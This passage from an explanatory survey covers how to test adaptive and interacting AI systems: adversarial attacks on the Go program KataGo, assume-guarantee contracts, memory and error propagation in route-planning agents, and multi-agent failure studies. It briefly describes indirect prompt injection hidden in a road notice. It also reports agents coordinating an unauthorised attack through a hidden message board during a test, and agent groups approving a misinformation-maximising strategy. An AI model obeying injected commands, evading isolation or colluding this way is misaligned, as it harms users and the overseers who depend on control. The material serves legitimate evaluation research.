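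For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a mathematical guarantee behind the first example. If a* is the policy with the best worst case, and v is its score in that worst case, then

U(a*, b) ≥ v for every b.

An unfamiliar opponent can then only improve the system's result. In theory, idealised self-play converges on such a policy, but real training on a large game stops well short of it.

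*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The training used 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo and rewarded the opponent only for beating that copy. The opponent could try out positions on the copy to see how it would reply, but had no access to the copy's internal numbers.

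KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move. When it examined 4,096, it was much stronger than the best human players, but the new opponent still won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. When it examined ten million, which could take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the opponent won 72 per cent of 50 games.

Most amateur Go players could beat the opponent, but it led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A member of the team who was a strong player learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong Go programs that ring attacks can beat.

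People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness. Rankings based on ordinary games depend on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. Here the attacker beat KataGo, which beat professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker.

### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers began to include the ring positions in its training. By May 2023, a new version had won all 50 of its test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the new version at 4,096 positions per move.

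*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines this defence and two others. The December 2023 version of KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training, but a new attacker won 91 per cent of games against it when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The attacker used a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The developers added examples of this trick to the training too, but another ring attack won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

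The second defence was a nine-round arms race in which a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. This attacker used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power and won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, again by capturing a ring.

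For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and ring attacks beat that program too. They suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that trains only against its own style of play is unlikely to explore such positions.

The defences meant that new attacks needed more computing power for each gain in win rate, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical. But the 50 wins out of 50 against the old attacker were a regression test, which showed that the developers had fixed one known problem. They gave little evidence of how the program would do against the next attacker, which would train against the repaired version.

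Wang and colleagues had also hoped that training with a population of opponents would help. In a test described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such methods produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but an attacker trained to exploit them still beat each one more than half the time. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence that superhuman programs have flaws.

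*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that held first place on an online strategy game's public ranking for two months and beat the game's strongest human players. This is good evidence of how the program performs against people who want to win, but KataGo had a similar record before anyone trained an attacker against it.

### Which partner should a test use?

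A misread hint in Hanabi, a captured ring in Go and a book priced at $23 million are all failures of interaction, but they require different measurements.

| | Unfamiliar partner | Hostile opponent | Feedback among ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other agent does | Follows habits that the system has not met | Searches for the system's weaknesses | Follows its own rule, using the system's output as an input |
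| What to measure | The average of U(a, b) over likely partners | The lowest U(a, b) that an opponent with a given budget can find | How both agents' behaviour develops as they run together |
| Example at the junction | A driver from a country with other customs | A prankster who steps out to make the vehicle stop | A waiting driver who pulls out when the vehicle slows |

To test how a system works with unfamiliar partners, a tester can draw partners at random from those it is likely to meet and use the statistics of ordinary reliability testing. The sample size is the number of partners. If 20 randomly chosen people each play a thousand games with an agent and all 20 work well with it, the tester has 20 independent observations, not 20,000. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident only that no more than 14 per cent of people would fail to work well with it.

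Random sampling is much less useful for measuring how a system performs against hostile opponents. A weakness that appears in one ordinary game in ten million hardly affects the average, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every game. Testers have to search for such weaknesses, and what they find depends on how hard they search. Tseng and colleagues therefore report how much computing power each attack needed, as well as how often it won.

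Feedback can occur even when all the agents are familiar and none is hostile. Testers with the source code of both pricing programs could still have missed the spiral unless they ran the two together for several rounds. One round would have shown a price rise of 27 per cent, which might have looked like a normal markup.

### Writing the other agents into the specification

Once b is fixed, U(a, b) depends only on a, and the other agent is part of the environment. An engineer could therefore add a line to the environment assumptions, W, such as "a waiting driver may pull out when the vehicle slows below 20 kilometres an hour", and test the vehicle with simulated drivers who do so. On this view, a specification that omits other agents' responses is incomplete in the same way as one that omits any other relevant fact about the environment.

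Treating another agent as part of the environment often works. Carroll and colleagues built a model of a human cook into a cooking game and trained an agent as if the cook were part of the kitchen. The agent did better with real people in three of five kitchens. In the other two, the model imitated human play poorly and the advantage largely disappeared. A planning program that relied on the model did even worse when its simulated partner behaved differently from the model, and it got stuck repeating the same actions.

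A more basic difficulty is that b may depend on a, whereas an environment assumption is supposed to hold whatever the machine does. Suppose the assumption "drivers wait for a gap of five seconds" is true on the day of the test. If drivers then learn that automated vehicles always brake for them, they may start to accept gaps of two seconds. The vehicle's own policy would then have made the assumption false. If β(a) is the policy others adopt in response to a, engineers need to know U(a, β(a)), but a test run before drivers adapt measures U(a, b).

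It is better to specify how people respond to the system than to fix what they do, but this requires a value for the response parameter β. For a new kind of vehicle, nobody has observed that response yet. A hostile opponent chooses its policy after studying the system, so a list of known attacks is out of date as soon as somebody trains a new attack.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers who build systems from many parts have a more disciplined way to write down what each part expects of the others. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Nuzzo (2024) defines it with sets of behaviours. If A contains all behaviours in which the assumptions hold, and G all those in which the guarantees hold, then a component with possible behaviours M satisfies the contract when

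M ∩ A ⊆ G,

or in words: whenever the assumptions hold, the component keeps its guarantees. An environment satisfies the contract if all its behaviours lie in A.

When two components work together, the combined guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂, and the combined assumption is

(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G₁ ∪ ¬G₂.

The outside world violates this assumption only if both components meet their guarantees and one component's own assumption is still unmet. Each component's guarantee can therefore satisfy part of the other's assumption.

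Contracts would have exposed the bookselling problem on paper. If profnath assumes that bordeebook's price never exceeds some limit L, it can guarantee a price of at most 0.9983L. If bordeebook assumes profnath's price stays within that guarantee, it can guarantee only that its own price stays below about 1.268L, which is more than profnath assumed. The two contracts are therefore incompatible for any positive L. If profnath adds a ceiling of $200, it can guarantee a price of at most $200 whatever bordeebook does, and bordeebook's price can never exceed $254.12. Each seller could check its own program without seeing the other's.

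The method works when someone has the authority to make every party accept a contract and engineers can check each guarantee separately. A carmaker can require a brake supplier to guarantee a stopping distance, and a marketplace could require every pricing program to have a ceiling. Graebener (2024), in *Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation*, also uses contracts to specify tests for autonomous systems, on the grounds that autonomous vehicles still lack a rigorous testing procedure.

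A contract offers no protection when its assumption is false. If a vehicle's contract assumes that other drivers stop at red lights and one doesn't, the vehicle satisfies the contract whatever it does, even if it speeds up. Contracts that depend on each other can fail in the same way. Suppose two vehicles meet at an intersection where the traffic lights are out, and each assumes that the other will cross first and guarantees to cross after it. Both wait forever, and neither has broken its contract because neither assumption came true. A traffic law can prevent this by making everyone give way to the right, but four vehicles that arrive together from four directions will then all wait.

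It is also hard to hold people to a contract's assumptions. The board game players who played with Hu and colleagues' agents had never agreed on what a hint about a blue card should mean. Assuming a particular meaning would have made coordination easy, but the assumption would have been false for most of the players.

Go shows that testing may not rule out failure even when the specification describes the other agent completely and correctly. The only assumption needed about a Go program's opponent is that it makes legal moves, and the rules enforce that. The attacker that beat KataGo never broke the rules, so a gap in the specification can't explain the defeat. But nobody can check that a program plays soundly in all of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and the attacker had to find only one kind of position in which KataGo played unsoundly.

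## How do AI agents built on language models strain test methods?

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An AI agent adds software that lets the model act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the result, and repeats the loop. Many agents also have a memory that they can write to and consult later.

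Suppose the company that runs the automated vehicle uses such an agent to plan routes. When the signals fail at a junction, the agent reads road notices on the web, checks the traffic and its notes from earlier days, and sends vehicles another way. The junction rule was easy to test because it had 9,608 possible inputs and three outputs, and it kept nothing from one input to the next. None of this is true of the route agent, whose behaviour depends on its history, as the learning junction rule's did, and on how the world responds to its actions.

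### Eight assumptions

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO defence bodies. They identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that established test methods rely on about the system under test, and they argue that agents weaken all eight. Although their subject is military, the methods include equivalence partitioning, boundary values and combinatorial testing, which civilian engineers also use.

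| Group | Assumption | How the route agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample | Two detours look alike on paper, but one passes a school as lessons end |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent finds a road notice on a website that no tester has seen |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and services is fixed | Somebody connects a parking service after the tests |
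| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Each run leaves notes that affect the next |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | A month of roadworks fills the memory, and the routes change |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Told to keep waiting times short, the agent starts to turn down long trips |
| Composability | Parts behave together as they did alone | One agent picks a road that closes at six, and another adds a charging stop that delays the vehicle until seven |
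| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and step in on time | A dispatcher has to approve 40 detours a minute |

The first assumption is again the uniformity hypothesis. A tester might put both detours in the class "adds less than two kilometres" and try only one. The junction rule chose from three commands, so the tester could at least see every kind of output. An agent assembles its actions as it goes, and nobody has a list of the detours it might construct.

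Changes in an agent's objective are hard to test because good and bad ones can look the same. If half the fleet has low batteries, turning down long trips may be what the company wants, or it may be a misreading of the instruction. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of such drift but no standard one.

A supervisor's approval rate is similarly ambiguous. A dispatcher who approves 99 per cent of an agent's detours may have an excellent agent or may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them, but they mostly don't assess the assumption that supervisors check what they approve, because that would take experiments with people.

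Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly inferred the strain agents put on all eight assumptions. They reasoned from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, without running any tests, and much of the literature they used is older than the agents now in service. For each assumption, they recorded how a property of agents violates it, which can identify a weakness but can't show how much it matters in practice. They also saw only public documents, so some testers may already have unpublished solutions. The review concludes that the documented methods do not support broad claims about a whole system, though narrower claims may still be possible.

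Three of the mechanisms deserve a closer look. They cause trouble even if an agent never recognises that it is being tested.

### Inputs that the agent fetches for itself

When a tester gives the junction rule an amber light at 30 metres, the tester knows the whole input. With the route agent, the tester chooses only the opening request, o₁. After that,

aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ) and oₜ₊₁ = E(aₜ),

where aₜ is the agent's action at step t, π is its policy, and E(aₜ) is whatever a tool or website returns. The agent's actions determine what it observes next. If 20 websites carry road news and the agent reads three of them, it can do so in 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different orders, even if the pages themselves never change.

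This makes it harder to tell what caused a failure. Suppose testers compare the agent's routes in fog and in clear weather. In fog, the agent also consults a weather site whose road map doesn't show that a bridge is closed, and it sends a vehicle to the bridge. The testers meant to vary only the weather, but the agent's sources changed too. They could give the agent saved copies of the web pages, but this has the same weakness as replayed traffic, since a new version of the agent may ask for a page that nobody saved.

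Fetched text can also contain instructions. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides a command in material that the agent is likely to read, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. A road notice might correctly report that Mill Street is closed and then add that all vehicles must use the ring road. Richard and colleagues point out that a conventional input check looks at type, format and permitted range, and the notice would pass all three. The junction rule does not have this weakness, because one red light cannot change how the rule responds to the next.

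### Memory that changes under the same version number

Retesting each new version keeps test evidence valid only if the version number covers everything that affects behaviour, and it usually doesn't cover an agent's memory.

Suppose a burst pipe closes Mill Street one morning, and the agent writes the note "avoid Mill Street in the mornings". Workers repair the pipe the same day, but a month later the agent is still sending vehicles past the school to avoid Mill Street. The model, code and tools have not changed. The agent passes the old tests if testers rerun them with an empty memory, as the p(i) notation would require.

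The note turned the observation that the street was closed into an inference that it would be closed on other mornings. Richard and colleagues describe the same problem at a change of shift, when an incoming operator receives the agent's observations and inferences mixed together and cannot tell them apart. Wiping the memory at every shift would restore the system the testers examined, but would also remove the continuity the operators wanted.

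The route agent's notes are free text, so testers cannot check every possible memory, which they could do for the learning junction rule. They also cannot rely on correcting a bad note. Richard and colleagues cite research suggesting that an agent's stored interpretations can keep affecting its behaviour after someone tries to correct them.

Most existing monitoring checks the incoming data, so it would miss the problem in this example, where the road notices are normal and only the agent's response to them has changed. If several agents share one memory, a single bad note can change all of them at once, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the change.

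### Errors carried from step to step

An agent's *trajectory* is the whole sequence of its observations, decisions and actions in one run. Each step becomes part of the input to the next, so an early mistake can lead to errors in every later step.

Suppose the agent goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps when everything before them was right. Its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. How often it ends up in the right place also depends on whether it can recover. Let p be the chance of going off course at any step and r the chance of getting back on course at the next. After many steps, the chance of being on course is about

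r / (r + p).

With an error rate of p = 0.01 per step and a recovery rate of r = 0.5, the agent is on course at the end of about 98 per cent of 50-step runs. If it never recovers, the figure is 61 per cent. A tester who checks each step separately, supplying a correct history each time, measures p but not r. Two agents could therefore score the same in step-by-step tests and perform very differently on the same job.

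A test that only compares the final route with an expected one has the opposite weakness, because it can pass a run that should fail. The agent might choose an open road after reading yesterday's notice, and be right only because nothing had changed overnight. It might also reach a good route by deleting a closure from the company's map.

Testers therefore need an oracle for trajectories, but a job usually has many acceptable trajectories. Another language model can read the record and judge it, though such judges are unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

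Repeated runs can also differ on many individual tasks even when their overall success rates match. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, ran customer-service agents built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with the setting for random variation at zero. The runs still differed, because small differences in what a simulated customer wrote sent the conversations in different directions. In one comparison of two set-ups that should have behaved alike, 13 of 100 tasks succeeded only in the first and another 13 only in the second, so the overall success rates were equal even though the outcomes differed on 26 tasks. For agents like these, a single successful rerun of a failed task after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

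### Do tests of single agents predict a group?

Developers often divide a job among several agents. An assume-guarantee contract between two of these agents is hard to draw up because they connect through messages that one writes and the other interprets, and neither agent's output has a fixed form.

Even the assumption that agents are working separately can be wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The agents were supposed to operate in isolation, as Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* notes.

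In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with groups of agents built on the same model. They wrote 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with other people's interests. Most of the team work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models.

In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that American regulators had penalised. For example, a regional bank wanted more customers and higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, the AI wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and the false articles tended to attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight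 times as much as discharging one.

Each task had a single-agent version and a group version. In the group version, either managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, or a project manager assigned work to several programmers. The single consultant also received the list of roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them, so the groups did not gain merely from a prompt that mentioned more points of view.

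With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A language model scored the proposals for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, using a rubric based on Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the groups, partly because they refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect score. Among proposals that addressed the client's request, the gap was still 2.27 points.

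The researchers checked the automated judge by having people who were not experts in ethics rate 74 of the proposals without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and groups 0.38, compared with the judge's 0.85 and 0.42. Both rated single agents higher, but the gap was larger in the judge's ratings (0.43, compared with 0.34).

### How the groups went wrong

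The transcripts suggest two explanations. When a manager divided up a job, any limit it did not write into the smaller tasks tended to disappear. An agent that prepared financial projections saw only the projections, while a single agent saw the whole problem. In the news task, the program combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 single-agent runs. In 37 of 50 group runs, the program relied on a language model alone.

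The other explanation is that objections did not spread. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored those agents and then left them off later messages. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy to maximise misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it with little review, even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

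Testing a single agent can greatly overstate how often a group will refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent refuses a harmful request 60 per cent of the time, and that a group of five complies if any member is willing. If the agents decide independently, the group refuses only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8 per cent of the time. Copies of one model would probably refuse together more often than this, but the group's rate could still be far below 60 per cent.

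The gap does depend on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated

score = β₁ × group + β₂ × newer model + β₃ × group × newer model,

plus a constant for the task. Here "group" and "newer model" are each 1 or 0. The effect of working in a group is β₁ for the older model and β₁ + β₃ for the newer one. On the ethics scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Group effect, Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Change with Opus 4.5 (β₃) | Group effect, Opus 4.5 |
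|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

The gap between single agents and groups nearly closed in two settings and stayed the same in the third, the news task. In that task, the newer model scored 0.213 higher when it worked alone, and groups improved by the same amount. A developer who tested only single agents would have seen a safer model in all three settings, but could not have told from those tests whether the gap had nearly closed or stayed the same.

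Shen and colleagues found a large gap between agents alone and in groups with Claude Sonnet 4, but little or none with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in groups, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its groups ineffective. All three models have newer successors, for which the gaps may differ in size. The experiment is good evidence that a group can behave worse than its members do alone, but it gives little indication of how often that happens.

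### Are these single-agent failures repeated?

A sceptic could say that a group of unreliable agents naturally fails more often than one, and that better agents would solve the problem. The Opus 4.5 results and some of the evidence about ordinary mistakes partly support this view.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of such mistakes. The team collected 1,642 records of group runs from seven popular software frameworks, in which the failure rate ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. They defined 14 kinds of failure after closely reading 150 records with human experts. The annotators agreed well on how to classify the failures (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and a language model then helped to label the full set.

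| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| System design, such as disobeying the task's specification | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input | 32.3% |
| Checking of the work | 23.5% |

Fewer than a third of the failures are labeled as failures between agents. A lone agent can also disobey its instructions or fail to check its work. But the labels describe what went wrong and do not establish why. Two annotators can agree that an agent disobeyed the specification without knowing whether it would have obeyed working alone.

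*MASLab* (2025) gives a more mundane cause of failure, formatting errors. In an analysis of one group method running on a small model, these errors accounted for 53 per cent of failures on one set of test questions and 57 per cent on another. The group produced no final answer in these cases because the model did not write its output in the required form. This looks like a weakness of the model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such errors. However, the method added a way for this weakness to cause failure, because it required the model to recruit other agents in a set format, which an agent answering alone would not have to do. The analysis singled out an unusually bad case, so its percentages should not be taken as typical of groups in general.

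*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that interaction alone can do damage. The agents in a group had to identify which part of the system had caused a failure. In one version, each agent reviewed the record and voted privately. In another, the agents read each other's assessments before voting. With the same agents and records, sharing assessments made the votes converge on one culprit, often the wrong one. Letting the agents question each other did not fix this. Without sharing or questioning, the votes beat a single outside judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

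Suppose five agents vote on an answer, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they all copy the first opinion, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time. A test of each agent alone would give the same result in both cases.

Some failures occur only when the agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures among such agents with Cemri and Pan's list and finds that some have no equivalent there. In one of these, an agent has a useful ability that the other agents never discover. Testing that agent alone cannot reproduce the failure, because the ability works.

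### Removing the interaction

To find out whether a failure arises from the group, testers have to remove the interaction between agents and see what changes. *SoK*, a review by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) of 197 works on the security of groups of agents, distinguishes four possibilities.

| Kind of effect | What happens without the interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays much the same | One route agent obeys a command hidden in a road notice, whether or not it has colleagues |
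| Amplified | The failure is rarer or does less harm | The agent passes the command on, and the whole fleet follows it |
| Caused by composition | The failure disappears | A sound route and a sound charging plan do not fit together |
| Structural | The question no longer makes sense | Two companies' agents collude to keep fares high |

Few evaluations make the necessary comparison. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of groups of agents. In 21 of them, the failure could have been inherited or amplified. A matched test with a single agent would have helped to tell which, but only six of the 21 included one. Thirty-six works studied effects that have no meaningful single-agent version. For these effects, the tester should keep the group and change the relation in question, for instance by cutting a line of communication. Twelve of the 36 did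 this. Some works studied several effects and appear in both counts.

The audit concerns attacks and security, so it may not describe tests of ordinary mistakes. Comparisons in those tests are often unfair too. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), most studies that compare ways of organising agents also change what information the agents can reach. A group may therefore have done better simply because it had more information.

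Yang and colleagues also found that membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 works, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents during a run. "Attack success rate" meant different things in different works. For example, if an attack succeeds on 5 per cent of messages and a run contains 20 independent messages, it succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent of runs, and either figure could be reported as the attack success rate.

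### Gains smaller than the noise

Run-to-run variation makes these comparisons even harder. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy set out to test two ways for agents to share information about failed attempts. In one, the agent read a summary of earlier failures before it began. In the other, the surrounding software added a warning whenever the agent repeated an action from a failed attempt. In a third set-up, agents shared nothing. Under each set-up, agents attempted 100 retail customer-service tasks twice.

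On the first attempt, there were no earlier failures to share, so all three set-ups should have done equally well. Yet the version with summaries beat the version with warnings by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012, after correction for multiple comparisons). When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the version with summaries came out 3 points behind. If they had stopped after one run, they could have credited a large gain to a mechanism that was not yet in use. On the second attempts in the original run, when there were failures to share, all three set-ups succeeded on 54 per cent of tasks, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

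In the cleanest comparison, the version with warnings and the one that shared nothing differed by 5 points over both runs (95 per cent confidence interval −2 to 12). Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then looked at ten published gains from coordination among agents, and seven were below 12 points.

They call this a motivation for better measurement, "not a verdict" on the published systems. The ten gains come from eight papers, which used different models, tasks and units. The noise also varied with the setting, from close to zero on 30 airline tasks to 20 points on 30 retail tasks with a stronger model. Nobody has measured the published systems' own variation in their original settings, so the result does not prove, as Richard and colleagues claim, that the seven gains are smaller than that variation. By contrast, Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy scenario 15 times, and the ethics gap they found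 with Opus 4.1 is so large that chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.0001).

For small gains, the number of tasks needed is daunting. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

tasks for each design. An improvement from 50 to 55 per cent takes about 1,560. Giving both designs the same tasks and comparing the results in pairs reduces the number to about 1,000. The retail benchmark has 114.

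## Which test methods cope better with adaptation and interaction?

Larger samples reduce noise, but they cannot supply a missing oracle, a partner that reacts or a history that nobody tried. Testers have other methods for these problems, but each lacks something the junction rule's 24 tests had, such as an exact expected output or a list of inputs drawn up in advance.

### Oracles without an expected output

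A tester who doesn't know the right output may still know how two outputs should be related. In *metamorphic testing*, the tester runs the system on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the system again and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected.

For the junction rule, rank the commands by caution, with "proceed" lowest and "stop" highest. Cross traffic should never make the vehicle less cautious, so for every signal and distance,

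caution(signal, distance, cross traffic) ≥ caution(signal, distance, no cross traffic).

The 9,608 inputs form 4,804 pairs that differ only in cross traffic, and the tester can check every pair without the table of commands. If the program returns "stop" on a clear road and "proceed" when somebody is crossing, at least one of the answers is wrong. But a program that always returns "proceed" satisfies the relation for every pair.

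Choosing a relation takes care. A vehicle needs more distance to stop on a wet road, so driving on at an amber light may be the right response at a distance where it could have stopped in the dry. The seemingly safe requirement that rain never turns a "stop" into a "proceed" could therefore fail a vehicle that responded correctly.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) applied the method to the obstacle detection in Baidu's Apollo driving software. They added ten random points to the laser scanner's data, all outside the area where the car would drive, which should not have made any obstacle disappear. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the software detected fewer obstacles than before. Nobody had to label the obstacles, but without labels the test could not reveal an obstacle that the software missed both with and without the added points.

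The method also suits the route-planning agent, because a notice about a closed street in another city should not change a route. But language-model agents vary from run to run, so a tester has to repeat the request many times with and without the notice and compare how often each route appears.

Another kind of oracle checks a property over a whole trajectory. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, write such properties in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest road user, then

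G[0,T] (d(t) ≥ 2)

means that the distance is at least two metres at every moment from 0 to T. The G stands for "globally". Any trajectory that keeps its distance passes, whichever route the vehicle takes.

The logic also gives each trajectory a score, called its robustness, which here is the smallest value of d(t) − 2. A vehicle whose closest distance is 2.4 metres scores 0.4, and one whose closest distance is 1.5 metres scores −0.5 and fails. The score makes a pass more informative because, after a score of 0.4, any other run must also pass if its distance always differs from the first run's by less than 0.4 metres.

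Somebody still has to write the properties, and a vehicle that never moves might satisfy this one. The tester would also need to require, for example, that the vehicle cross the junction within two minutes.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Once each run has a score, a computer can search a closed-loop simulation for runs with low ones.

In *adaptive stress testing*, the search controls disturbances such as a pedestrian's changes of speed and errors in sensor readings. The tester supplies a model that gives each disturbance aₜ a probability in the current situation sₜ. Among the runs that end in failure, the search looks for the one with the largest value of

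Σ ln P(aₜ | sₜ),

which is the most probable one. Suppose one simulated crash needs a burst of speed from the pedestrian that has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Another needs three independent sensor errors with a probability of 1 in 20 each, or 1 in 8,000 together. The search prefers the crash with the pedestrian, which developers should probably fix first. In 2018, Koren and colleagues used the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The ranking is only as good as the probabilities in the model.

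Like replayed traffic, a fixed sequence of disturbances may stop working after the next software update. Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a chase on a grid. An adversary traps a fleeing agent by moving up three times and left twice, but the same five moves will almost certainly fail if the agent can run twice as fast. They therefore trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The resulting policy chooses each move based on the current positions.

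On a 4 × 4 grid, where the agent moved two cells at a time, the trained adversary caught it from 68 per cent of starting positions. Ten adversaries with random policies averaged about 10 per cent. The researchers then changed the conditions without retraining the adversary.

| New condition | Trained adversary | Random adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 × 10 grid | 9.3% | 0.3% |
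| Agent moves four cells at a time | 72.5% | 2.9% |

Reusing an adversary can save developers a great deal of work after each update, but it can also mislead testers. On the 10 × 10 grid, the adversary failed from more than 90 per cent of starting positions, and a tester might wrongly credit the fleeing agent for this. Qin and colleagues also prove a condition under which a failure carries over to the changed system. If the adversary makes the original system fail by a margin τ, the changed system fails too as long as its behaviour stays within a distance ε of the original's, where ε is smaller than τ.

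They then tested two simple driving programs in a simulator. In one experiment, the adversary was a car that merged into the lane of the vehicle under test. The adversary caused a collision in 71 per cent of runs after two and a half hours of training, and in 76 per cent after nearly nine and a half hours. Ordinary drivers don't try to cause collisions, so these figures don't estimate how often such a vehicle would crash.

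An unrestricted adversary could ram the vehicle, so the tester has to limit the adversary's behaviour. Qin and colleagues rank the adversary's rules by priority and design the reward so that breaking a more important rule brings a larger penalty. In a test at a traffic light, the adversary drives ahead of the vehicle towards a yellow signal and tries to make the vehicle behind run the red light. The adversary may not drive backwards or run the red light itself. It could perhaps succeed by driving slowly and then crossing at the last moment with the vehicle close behind.

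Even legal behaviour can make a collision unavoidable. The merging car had to start ahead of the vehicle under test, but the vehicle under test only had to keep a safe distance, regardless of who was at fault. Developers should therefore check whether a careful driver could have avoided the crash before they change the software.

Simulation is also slow. In Qin and colleagues' test of a program that follows another car, a run took about 30 seconds, so a thousand runs would take around eight hours. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, try to reduce this time. An evolutionary search keeps the hardest scenarios it has found, alters and combines them, and tests the results. Humeniuk and colleagues add a program trained on substitute scores, which are quick to compute and derived from knowledge of the task,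 so the search needs the full simulator less often.

A search that finds no failure is weak evidence that none exists, as KataGo's developers learned when retrained attackers beat their repaired program.

### From hard tests to a failure rate

Deliberately hard tests produce too many failures, but a tester who knows how much harder they are can correct for it. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the tests. Each failure then counts with an *importance weight* of p(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure rate is

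(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed tests,

where n is the total number of tests. A situation that is a thousand times as common in the tests as on the road gets a weight of one thousandth.

Suppose a waiting driver pulls out in front of the vehicle at one junction in 10,000, and the vehicle hits one in 50 of these drivers. The true rate is two collisions per million junctions. The tester makes the driver pull out in half of the simulated runs.

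| Situation | Probability on the road | Probability in the tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver pulls out | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
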